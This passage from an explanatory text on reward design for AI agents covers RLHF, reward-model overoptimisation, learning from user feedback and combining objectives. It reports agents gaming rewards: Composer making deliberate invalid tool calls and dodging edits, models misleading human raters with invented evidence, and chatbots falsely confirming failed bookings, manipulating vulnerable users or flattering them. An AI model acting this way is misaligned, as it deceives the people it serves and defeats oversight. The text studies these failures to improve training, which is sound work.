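If the check gives a correct answer 1 and a wrong one 0, and the judge adds between 0 and 0.3, a wrong answer earns at most 0.3 and a correct one at least 1. The judge can rank correct answers against each other, and wrong ones too, but it can't put a wrong answer above a correct one.

In the full method, the agent makes an attempt, reads Agent-RRM's critique and tries again. GRPO compares the first and second attempts in one group. After training, the agent works without critiques. The table shows the percentage of questions that an 8-billion-parameter agent answered correctly on three benchmarks.

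| Training signal | GAIA (text only) | WebWalkerQA | xbench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer check | 34.0 | 43.5 | 32.0 |
| Check and judge's score | 36.9 | 45.3 | 41.0 |
| Check, judge's score and critiques | 43.7 | 46.2 | 43.0 |

Both additions helped on all three benchmarks, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The GAIA percentages are consistent with a set of about 100 questions, so adding scores alone produced about three more correct answers. The version with critiques also learned from twice as many attempts per question, which may explain part of its lead. On the two benchmarks where the researchers varied the judge's weight, results levelled off between 0.2 and 0.4 and declined slightly at 0.5.

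Judges can also look for faults in the tests. Before training a coding agent, the Qwen Team had a judge agent inspect each task's instructions, code and tests, and removed tasks whose instructions were unclear or whose tests didn't check what the instructions asked for. Training on the remaining tasks gave better results on two software benchmarks and similar results on a third. Faulty tasks were especially common among those an earlier model had never solved, so faults in the tasks may have caused some of its apparent failures.

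## What happens when human approval is the reward?

Tests, reference answers and rubrics are proxies for what a person wanted. Developers can also ask that person, or watch how they react, and reward the agent for their approval. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that this can teach behaviour for which nobody has written a reward function. People compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the one with the better behaviour. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 of these choices.

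### From comparisons to a reward

Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people give them more consistently than scores. The policy gradient needs a number for each trajectory, though. The Bradley–Terry model supplies one by assuming that every trajectory has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of someone preferring one trajectory to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

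$$\Pr(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}, \qquad r_1 - r_2 = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the share of people who prefer $y_1$. A 60% preference corresponds to a reward gap of $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. A 90% preference corresponds to 2.20, and an even split to zero.

A reward model is usually a language model that outputs one number instead of text. Developers fit it to a set of comparisons by minimising

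$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the answer that the person preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ is the function in the first formula. If the model scores the preferred answer 2.20 higher, the loss is 0.11. If it scores that answer 2.20 lower, the loss is 2.30. Reinforcement learning then uses the fitted score as $R(\tau)$.

The formula assumes that preferences are consistent. If people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 60% of the time, the two odds of 1.5 multiply to 2.25, so the formula predicts they will prefer A to C 69% of the time. Real preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that.

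Optimisation can also make a model almost always do what only a small majority prefers. Suppose 60% of customers prefer short messages, so short messages receive 0.41 more reward. With $\beta = 0.1$ for the penalty on diverging from the reference model, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a short message by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. If the model originally wrote short messages half the time, it would now write them 98% of the time.

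### Overoptimising the reward model

At best, a reward model is accurate only on behaviour similar to the examples people compared. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens outside that range in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed far more ratings than people could supply, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters. They fitted smaller reward models to its comparison labels, then trained policies against the smaller models.

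The smaller model's score kept rising during training. The score from the simulated human rose, peaked and fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the simulated human's score followed

$$R_{\text{true}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. In these experiments, a KL penalty worked much like stopping early, and did not buy a better true score at a given distance from the starting policy.

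The problem remains in methods such as DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which train the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar rise and fall for these methods.

One remedy is to keep collecting feedback on the policy's current behavior. When Christiano and colleagues stopped updating the reward model during training on the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without scoring any, which produced endless rallies. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) proposes a cheaper way to do this. The training program samples fresh outputs, collects an expert's written assessments of them, and uses those assessments to rewrite the reward model's prompt.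 In the experiments, another language model plays the expert.

### Rating a reply or a whole conversation

In most early work on chatbots, raters compared single replies. This suits agents poorly because the value of a reply depends on what happens next. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that lacks the information to answer well. Answering directly looks better than asking the user for it until the rater sees how each conversation continues. A shop agent that asks "Shall I go ahead?" is at the same disadvantage when raters see only that reply.

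They tested this with one small language model acting as a teacher and another as its student. Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, supplied the preferences. One version of the teacher learned from comparisons of single replies, which Gemini judged by their effect on the whole conversation. Another learned from comparisons of complete conversations. When both versions used ordinary reward models, Gemini preferred the teacher trained on complete conversations 54.8% of the time at 770 million parameters and 82.0% at 3 billion.

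The researchers also dropped the Bradley–Terry assumption. Their method, MTPO, looks for a policy that holds up against every rival:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} \Pr(\pi \succ \pi')$$

The current model holds two conversations, and a preference model estimates the chance that a rater would prefer one to the other. That estimate is the reward, so it changes with the policy instead of staying tied to old data. With the smaller teacher, Gemini preferred the best version of MTPO to the conversation-level reward model 71.2% of the time. Since Gemini had also supplied the training preferences, the result shows that the method fits a given rater's taste well, but not that students learn more.

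In *Regressing the Relative Future*, Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) keep the reward model but change how the agent learns from it, using a method called REFUEL.

1. The model talks to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn.
2. It writes two alternative replies, $y$ and $y'$, and continues both conversations to the end.
3. A reward model scores the two complete conversations, giving $R$ and $R'$.
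4. Training changes the relative odds of the two replies to match the difference in scores:

$$\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(y')} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y')} \approx \eta\,(R - R')$$

With $\eta = 1$, a reply whose conversation scores 0.41 higher becomes 1.5 times as likely relative to its alternative. The score difference from a single pair of continuations is noisy but correct on average.

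The experiments separate the effects of two components. The table shows the average share of turns at which GPT-4 preferred an 8-billion-parameter model's conversations after training to its conversations before training.

| Source of the earlier turns | Training only the last reply | Training replies at every turn |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in a dataset | 51.5% | 54.2% |
| The model's own conversations | 54.2% | 56.6% (REFUEL) |

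Each change added two or three points, which is modest for a test on 500 prompts. REFUEL did best late in the conversation, beating a 70-billion-parameter model at the fourth and fifth turns, though the larger model was ahead on average (61.2%).

In a second test, which used questions fixed in advance, the reward model and GPT-4 ranked the training methods differently. Training only the last reply in conversations from the dataset produced a higher reward-model score than REFUEL (0.93 against 0.87) but a lower win rate as judged by GPT-4 (70.4% against 79.6%). The model trained this way had also moved further from the starting model, as one would expect if it had begun to exploit the reward model.

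### Learning from people at work

Unlike these experiments, *The Verification Horizon* uses records of people doing their jobs. They were senior software engineers at the Qwen Team's own company who worked with a coding assistant every day. The paper argues that users' wishes are too varied for one fixed reward model to capture, and that a stronger agent would exploit the gaps. Training therefore uses the engineers' reactions directly, without fitting a reward model.

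A Qwen model inferred the ratings from the engineers' messages, reading each one for what it implied about the assistant's previous response. "Revert it" counts as negative, for example. The data contain 125,528 trajectories and 535,737 labelled rounds, where a round is one user message with the assistant's complete response. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the labels were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Satisfied engineers usually moved on to the next request, and the labelling model had instructions to choose neutral when in doubt.

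Such data rarely include both a liked and a disliked response to the same request. The team found only 9,253 usable pairs, but about 79,000 clear and reasonable complaints. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization) suits such data because it only requires each response to be rated good or bad. The team's version, Span-KTO, applies KTO to parts of a trajectory.

1. Cut the trajectory into spans at the user's messages and give each span the label inferred from the user's reaction.
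2. For each positive or negative span $k$, add up $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over its tokens. The sum $r_k$ shows how much more likely the span has become since training began.
3. Subtract $z$, a running average of these sums.
4. Minimise the following loss, which makes approved spans more likely and rejected ones less likely:

$$\ell_k = \begin{cases} -\lambda_w\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_k - z)\big) & \text{if the user approved} \\ -\lambda_l\,\sigma\big(-\beta(r_k - z)\big) & \text{if the user objected} \end{cases}$$

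5. Train on neutral spans by plain imitation.

The coefficients $\lambda_w$ and $\lambda_l$ weight praise and complaints, respectively. Because $\sigma$ flattens at both ends, the gradient shrinks once a span's probability has moved far from the average.

On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, plain imitation of all the data scored 54.2% and Span-KTO scored 59.8%. On an internal benchmark, the score rose from 14.8% to 28.1%. The team chose $\beta$ using SWE-bench itself, which inflates the result a little, but the worst of the three values they tried still scored 56.4%.

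Simply leaving out the work that users had rejected produced a lower average score over three SWE-bench versions than imitating everything (37.2% versus 41.8%). A rejected span can contain a lot of competent work around one mistake.

The gain is good evidence that reactions contain useful information. It is weaker evidence about ordinary users, because these reactions came from professional engineers who could read and run the code. The agent was also trained offline, on stored conversations, so it could not discover new ways to please the engineers.

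Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains on live user feedback. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes learning from which code suggestions users accept or reject, for a model that handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes extending the approach to Composer, the company's coding agent. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it before release.

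In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The company reported these figures itself, without error margins, and they measure much the same reactions that the training rewards.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid penalties. The training program originally discarded attempts with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make an invalid call on tasks it would probably fail. It later learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits dropped until the developers changed the reward.

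Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without a numerical verdict. They show the model the user's next message and measure how this changes the probability of each token in the earlier answer:

$$A_i = \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ before the model sees the user's follow-up message, and $q_i$ is its probability afterwards. Suppose a user asks for YES or NO only, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains. The words after "YES" are less likely once the model has seen the complaint, so training discourages them.

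The researchers trained on 14,000 logged chats. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a judge model to compare answers, one 8-billion-parameter model rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. A smaller model rose from 37.9% to 46.1%, but lost 1.2 points on a set of hard prompts that included mathematics and coding. The method has not yet had a comparable test on agents that use tools. It also treats the user's message as correct, so a mistaken complaint would train the model incorrectly.

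### When people approve of the wrong thing

The problems so far came from models of human approval, but people's actual approval can also be wrong, and training can make it wrong more often. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models on learned human preferences to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. People then had three to ten minutes to decide whether each result was correct, and the researchers compared these verdicts with the true answers.

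People approved more of the models' results after training, but the models were no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong results rose by 24.1% for the reading questions and 18.3% for the programs. The trained models selected or invented supporting evidence, and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests people tried. Raters with more time would probably have caught more of these problems, but few customers have more time than the raters did.

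A policy can also learn which people are easy to please. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. In a booking task, the chatbot learned to tell users that a booking had gone through when the system had returned an error. In other tasks, where at most 2% of users were open to manipulation, the chatbot learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else.

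The policy gradient allows this because it adjusts each action given the conversation so far, and a user's messages reveal a lot about them. The problem is also hard to find because it appears in only some conversations. If 2% of conversations are affected, a reviewer who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of seeing none of them. Williams and colleagues tried adding safety training and filtering the data with a judge model. Both helped in some settings, but in others they led to subtler forms of the same behaviour.

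A milder failure reached the public in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, start flattering users and endorsing their doubts and bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company writes that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

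The new model had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a trial had seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released the model. OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, but it does show that measuring approval in a trial won't reveal a fault that people approve of.

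### People reward what they can see

Most of these failures happen because a person's approval depends on what they see and believe at the time, and the agent influences both. In the shop, suppose 90% of customers prefer a message promising the black bottle over D's message that there is none. Before the parcel arrives, they have no reason to distinguish A, B and C. Once it arrives, 90% prefer the right bottle over D's honest failure, and 75% prefer D's honest failure over the wrong bottle. These preferences give the following Bradley–Terry scores and group-relative advantages.

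| Rollout | Score before delivery | Advantage | Score after delivery | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: asks, makes the right exchange | 2.20 | +0.58 | 3.30 | +0.96 |
| B: makes the right exchange without asking | 2.20 | +0.58 | 3.30 | +0.96 |
| C: orders the wrong colour, reports success | 2.20 | +0.58 | 0 | −1.35 |
| D: finds nothing, reports that honestly | 0 | −1.73 | 1.10 | −0.58 |

Early ratings reinforce C's false report exactly as much as A's correct one, but late ratings put C last. Neither kind of rating distinguishes A from B, because confirmation is the shop's rule, and customers who got the right bottle may not mind that nobody asked them to confirm.

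Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Let $J$ be the average true value of a policy's trajectories to the person, and $J_{\text{seen}}$ the average value the person believes they have, given what they could observe. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which the person overestimates trajectories and $E^-$ the average amount by which they underestimate them. Then

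$$J_{\text{seen}} - J = E^+ - E^-$$

Training on approval maximises $J_{\text{seen}}$. If the policy it selects has a lower $J$ than the truly best policy, its $J_{\text{seen}}$ is still at least as high, so its $E^+ - E^-$ must be larger. This means the person overestimates the selected policy more than the best one, underestimates it less, or both.

The researchers call the first effect deceptive inflation, and one of their examples is an agent that hides error messages while installing software. The second is overjustification, where the agent gives up real value to make its good work visible, such as by producing long logs that nobody needs. Either can happen without the agent intending to deceive. C may have entered the wrong colour by accident, but training on early ratings would still reinforce this. The theorem doesn't establish how large either effect will be.

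*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) reports a small test on customer-service tasks from τ²-bench. Each night, a small language model trained on attempts that a separate reader had accepted based on simulated customers' reactions. The customers could see the conversation but not the database. The reader interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Performance collapsed, though the feedback may not explain all of the decline, because the models were tiny and even training on true successes lowered the overall score.

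### What users know, and how to ask them

Despite all this, users have information that tests lack. In the Qwen Team's data, 21.1% of the complaints were about misunderstandings and 6.3% were about changes nobody had asked for, such as an overwritten file. Jackson and colleagues add that a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas live users who need working code complain, at least if they notice the cheating.

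Evaluators are more likely to notice bad advice after seeing its result. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a form of this with chatbots that advise shoppers. Evaluators saw a simulated outcome of following the advice before they gave feedback. In a study with real users, chatbots trained this way helped people reach their goals more often, and satisfied them more, than chatbots trained on immediate feedback. Developers may therefore not have to wait for real outcomes, provided that the simulation is accurate enough.

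Kongsilp's experiments on WebShop support the same conclusion. The simulated user knew how each purchase had turned out but was sometimes polite about failures. One version of the reader classified "thank you so much for trying" as success, and three of five training runs collapsed after the first night. The next version ignored any reaction that wasn't a clear verdict. After two weeks, four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60, close to the 63 from training on true outcomes.

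The stricter reader, however, left few examples to learn from. By day 60 those four runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, while training on true outcomes still gave 62. Across 97 two-week runs, those with a larger share of failures among the accepted attempts tended strongly to have lower final scores (a rank correlation of −0.81), but clean feedback did not keep the model from declining later.

Developers can also ask people about things they can judge. Non-experts have difficulty rating finished software, so the agent in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) takes the user through a series of smaller decisions and turns the answers into a requirements document. The users' feedback along the way helps train the agent, though the users in the training runs are simulated. The shop could similarly show customers the order record before asking for a rating, which would give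 them a chance to spot C's wrong colour before the parcel leaves.

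## How can several objectives be combined in one training signal?

A shop wants its agent to make the right exchange, ask before making it, report truthfully and not waste tool calls. Scorers can grade each separately, but training needs a single number. Combining the scores into one is called scalarisation, and the method developers choose affects what the agent learns.

### Is one number enough?

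Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that any goal or purpose can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton build on this idea in *Reward is Enough* (2021) and argue that maximising reward is enough to explain intelligence and all its abilities. They add that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues dispute this in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) and argue for keeping the objectives separate, as a vector.

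Whether the hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, points out. Suppose a goal is a ranking of possible outcomes, including gambles between them. Bowling and colleagues take this approach in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) and work out which rankings a reward can represent. They neither confirm nor refute the hypothesis, but list the conditions under which it holds:

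- Any two outcomes are comparable.
- The ranking has no cycles.
- Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better.
- If one outcome is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
- The ranking behaves consistently when the same step comes before two alternatives, which lets rewards add up over time.

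These conditions exclude some reasonable goals. A manager may believe that no number of successful exchanges makes up for one unauthorised exchange. This view violates the fourth condition, because any gamble with some chance of an unauthorised exchange is then worse than an honest failure. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes more generally that a reward can't encode goals whose values are incomparable or have no common scale.

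Abel and colleagues proved another limit in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). For some tasks, no reward will work if it depends only on the current situation and action. For example, suppose an agent may walk in any direction as long as it never turns. If north, south, east and west are equally good at every step, a zigzag scores as well as a straight line.

An outcome signal largely avoids Abel and colleagues' problem because it scores the whole trajectory, so a program can check whether the agent turned. But training still maximises an average of these scores, and some requirements, such as "at most 5% of exchanges without confirmation", apply to the policy as a whole, so no single transcript can meet or break them.

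### Weighted sums and the price of a violation

The usual way to combine scores is to give each one a weight and add them up:

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n$$

Suppose the shop agent succeeds 60% of the time if it asks for confirmation and 80% if it doesn't. With 1 point for success and a penalty of $w$ for not asking, the agent earns 0.6 on average if it asks and $0.8 - w$ if it doesn't. Not asking earns more whenever $w$ is below 0.2.

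This assumes that the scorer catches every violation. If it catches a share $d$ of them and wrongly penalises a share $f$ of the careful attempts, asking is better only if

$$0.6 - fw > 0.8 - dw, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w > \frac{0.2}{d-f}$$

With $d = 0.25$, the penalty has to exceed 0.8 if there are no false alarms, and 1 if 5% of careful attempts trigger one.

A very large penalty can instead teach the agent not to attempt hard tasks. If a careful agent succeeds on a hard task only 10% of the time, and false alarms trigger a penalty of $w$ on 5% of its attempts, its average reward is $0.1 - 0.05w$. This is negative once $w$ is above 2, so the agent earns more by doing nothing. The designer therefore needs a penalty larger than the biggest benefit of breaking the rule on any task, but small enough that the agent still attempts the hard ones. Sometimes no penalty meets both conditions.

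### When adding up scores hides differences

With GRPO, group normalisation can also erase differences that the separate scores captured. The table gives the three scores from the running example. D counts as having kept the confirmation rule because it changed nothing.

| Rollout | Task done | Confirmation rule kept | Honest report | Sum | Advantage from the sum | Normalised separately, then added |
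|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: asks, makes the right exchange | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | +1.41 | +2.15 |
| B: makes the right exchange without asking | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −0.15 |
| C: orders the wrong colour, reports success | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1.41 | −2.15 |
| D: finds nothing, reports that honestly | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | +0.15 |

B and D have the same sum, so GRPO treats them alike even though they failed in different ways. The last column comes from a method by Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from the chip maker NVIDIA. GDPO calculates a group-relative advantage for each objective and then adds the advantages:

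$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \bar{r}_k}{s_k}$$

Here $\bar{r}_k$ and $s_k$ are the group's mean and standard deviation on objective $k$. A second normalisation over the whole batch keeps the updates from growing as developers add objectives.

Unequal weights could also have separated B from D. For example, giving confirmation a weight of 1.5 produces sums of 3.5, 2, 1.5 and 2.5. But normalising the sum also discards the size of the gap between unequal totals. In Liu and colleagues' simplest example, two attempts each receive two pass/fail scores. GRPO gives the attempts the same pair of advantages whether their totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, while GDPO makes the advantages twice as large in the second case.

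The tool-calling experiment used one reward for correct calls and another for the required output format. Over five training runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and used the correct format 80.7% of the time, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation preserves some of the lost information, but the model trained that way never learned the format (0% correct). On programming tasks with three rewards, models trained with GDPO and GRPO passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO led to fewer programs that crashed or failed to compile, and fewer overlong answers.

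*Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses GDPO to train a search agent on a weighted sum of separately normalised rewards.

As a side effect, separate normalisation amplifies the penalty for rare faults, just as it amplifies the reward for rare successes. D scores higher than B because only one of the four attempts broke the confirmation rule, while two failed the task. In a group of 16 where one attempt breaks a rule, that attempt gets −3.87 for it and the others get +0.26 each. Such a large penalty may be welcome for a serious violation, but the same arithmetic also magnifies meaningless differences on an objective that the agent has nearly mastered.

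He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, try to correct this by changing the weights during training. They measure how much each reward still varies over a batch, relative to its mean, and divide the weight in proportion:

$$w_k = \frac{\mathrm{CV}_k}{\sum_l \mathrm{CV}_l}, \qquad \mathrm{CV}_k = \frac{\text{standard deviation of } r_k}{\text{mean of } r_k}$$

In tool-calling runs, the reward for correct calls levelled off after 25 to 30 updates, while the format reward was still low. SAW then moved weight to the format reward, and the model learned the format sooner. SAW adds less than 3% to training time, whereas a competing method that compares the objectives' gradients added around 160% to 190%.

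The gains in final performance were small. The table shows accuracy on a standard test of function calling.

| Model size | GRPO | GRPO with SAW | GDPO | GDPO with SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 32.6% | 33.5% | 33.8% | 34.0% |
| 3 billion | 36.3% | 36.4% | 35.6% | 36.6% |

The figures average repeated tests of the trained models, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs. At 3 billion parameters, GDPO without SAW did slightly worse than GRPO, so its advantage in Liu and colleagues' experiments may not hold in other settings.

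SAW's weighting is also questionable for safety. If an agent succeeds at 20% of tasks and obeys a safety rule in 95% of attempts, the coefficients are 2.0 for success and 0.23 for the safety rule. The safety rule then gets only about 10% of the weight, although one violation in 20 may be far too many. Designers can multiply SAW's weights by fixed priorities, but they would have to know in advance how far the automatic weight will fall.

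### What no weights can choose

Now suppose an agent can handle a request in three ways, scored from 0 to 1 for usefulness and for safety:

- Reckless: (1, 0)
- Refusing: (0, 1)
- Careful: (0.45, 0.45)

A designer may well prefer the careful option, but no weighted sum ranks it first. If the weights add up to 1, the careful option always scores 0.45, while one of the other two scores at least 0.5 because at least one weight is 0.5 or more.

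All three options are Pareto optimal, meaning that none of the others is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites weighted sums' limited ability to find balanced Pareto-optimal solutions as a reason to look for other methods.

However, a policy that is reckless in half of its episodes and refuses in the other half averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats the careful option on both objectives. If only averages matter, the weighted sum gave the right result by ruling out the careful option. But the alternating policy is completely unsafe in half of its episodes, while the careful option never is. The designer has to decide whether the requirement applies on average or in every episode.

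If it applies in every episode, a different formula can help. Using the lower of each episode's two scores as the reward gives 0 for the reckless and refusing options and 0.45 for the careful one. This reward is still a single number, and the policy gradient works with it as well as with any other, so this failure comes from adding the scores, not from reducing them to one number.

### A limit with an adjustable price

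If the requirement applies on average, designers can state it as a constraint. Let $r$ be the task reward and $c$ a cost, such as 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The aim is then

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c] \leq d$$

where $d$ is the highest acceptable average cost. The standard approach uses a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which acts as an adjustable price for violations:

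1. Train the policy for a while on the reward $r - \lambda c$.
2. Measure the average cost of its attempts.
3. Raise $\lambda$ if the cost is above the limit and lower it if the cost is below: $\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha(\mathbb{E}[c] - d)\big)$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment.

In the shop, the designer no longer has to know that skipping the question is worth 0.2. With a limit of 5%, $\lambda$ rises until skipping is no longer worthwhile. But $\lambda$ may then keep moving back and forth across 0.2, because the best policy always skips when $\lambda$ is below 0.2 and never skips when it is above. In a doctoral thesis on constrained learning, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri (2025) writes that such methods often oscillate or satisfy their constraints only weakly.

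Imperfect detection causes a different problem here than with a fixed penalty. The multiplier will rise enough to enforce the limit, but only on the violations that the scorer detects. If the scorer detects a quarter of all violations, a measured rate of 5% means a true rate of 20%.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought this approach to language models. People compared pairs of answers for helpfulness and, separately, for harmlessness. They also marked each answer as safe or unsafe, using a list of 14 kinds of harm. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness choices and a cost model on the harmlessness choices and safety labels, with positive costs for harmful answers and negative costs for harmless ones. Separating the questions made raters agree with each other more often, 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one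 overall preference.

The multiplier followed a slightly different rule, which keeps it positive:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C$$

where $J_C$ is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. With the settings for the last round of training ($\lambda = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.04$), an average cost 2 points over the limit raises $\lambda$ by about 8%.

After three rounds, the share of harmful answers on the test prompts had fallen from 53.1% to 2.5%, and human evaluators also rated the model as more helpful. These gains can't all be attributed to the multiplier, because each round also used new human labels and the later rounds added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. A more direct test compared the multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more favoured one objective at the other's expense. Weights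 of 1 and 2 did better, but still not as well as the adjustable multiplier, according to GPT-4's judgments. All these results are for single replies to chat messages.

Dai and colleagues first wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero. They found this hard to achieve with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. An average allows very safe answers to offset harmful ones. In the later rounds the limit was −3, and nine answers at −4 with one harmful answer at +6 would meet it.

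Li and colleagues' comparison of methods on another model, Mistral-7B, suggests that this can matter in practice. Higher scores are better in both middle columns.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Share of harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 | 1.8 | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.5 | −11.8 | 38.9% |
| Safety only | −7.2 | 13.1 | 99.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.0 | 1.8 | 68.4% |
| Gradient-based method | 7.5 | 7.9 | 83.8% |

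Safe RLHF made the model more helpful but no safer, probably because the untrained model's average cost was already on the safe side of the limit, which is zero in Li and colleagues' statement of the problem, so nothing pushed the multiplier up. Yet almost a third of the answers were harmful. A stricter limit, or a cost that counted harmful answers, might have changed the result.

The last row shows Li and colleagues' method, which calculates a separate gradient for each objective, rescales the gradients and looks for a combined direction that improves every objective at once. It worked better here, but it has no setting for an acceptable rate of harm.

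Other researchers have tried to make the constraint stricter. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF, which replaces the limit on average cost with a guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty instead of a moving multiplier. In the shop, any fixed penalty above 0.2 would be enough if the scorer detects every violation.

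### Gates

Like the stricter shop check that requires a recorded yes, a gate cancels the task reward whenever the agent breaks a rule:

$$R = \begin{cases} r_{\text{task}} & \text{if the agent broke no rule} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The gate applies to each episode, so good behavior in other episodes can't make up for a violation. Designers don't have to choose a weight, but without one they can't raise the penalty when detection is poor. If the scorer catches a share $d$ of violations, skipping the question earns $0.8(1-d)$ and asking earns 0.6, so skipping still earns a higher reward when $d$ is below 25%.

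A gate also doesn't discourage violations in attempts that would fail anyway, because the agent scores 0 whether or not it breaks the rule. Training may even encourage the agent to break the rule as a last resort, if doing so could rescue the task without being noticed. Adding a separate penalty for each violation makes a failed attempt that breaks the rule score lower than one that doesn't.

Gates also help with secondary objectives such as length or cost. In one experiment by Liu and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model earned 1 point for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and another for using at most 4,000 tokens. Because short answers are much easier to learn than correct ones, the model learned to be brief first, and its accuracy dropped early in training.

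Lowering the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how many answers exceeded the length limit, while lowering it to 0.25 had a clear effect. GRPO's normalisation may partly explain this, because it cancels the weight whenever all the answers in a group are wrong and differ only in whether they meet the limit.

The researchers then gave the length point only to correct answers. The table shows the results on AIME, the mathematics competition.

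| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length point for any short answer | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, length point for any short answer | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length point only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length point only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the gate, both algorithms produced more correct answers and more overlong ones. Only the combination of GDPO and the gate did better than the untrained model on both measures. The weight also became a more reliable control, because lowering it now steadily increased the share of long answers.

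Developers of larger models use similar methods. He and colleagues name DeepSeek-V3.2 as an example of a leading model trained with several rewards. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (Yuan, Diao and colleagues, 2026) lists Microsoft's 2026 technical report on its MAI-Thinking-1 model among the works that use gates.

### Putting one objective first

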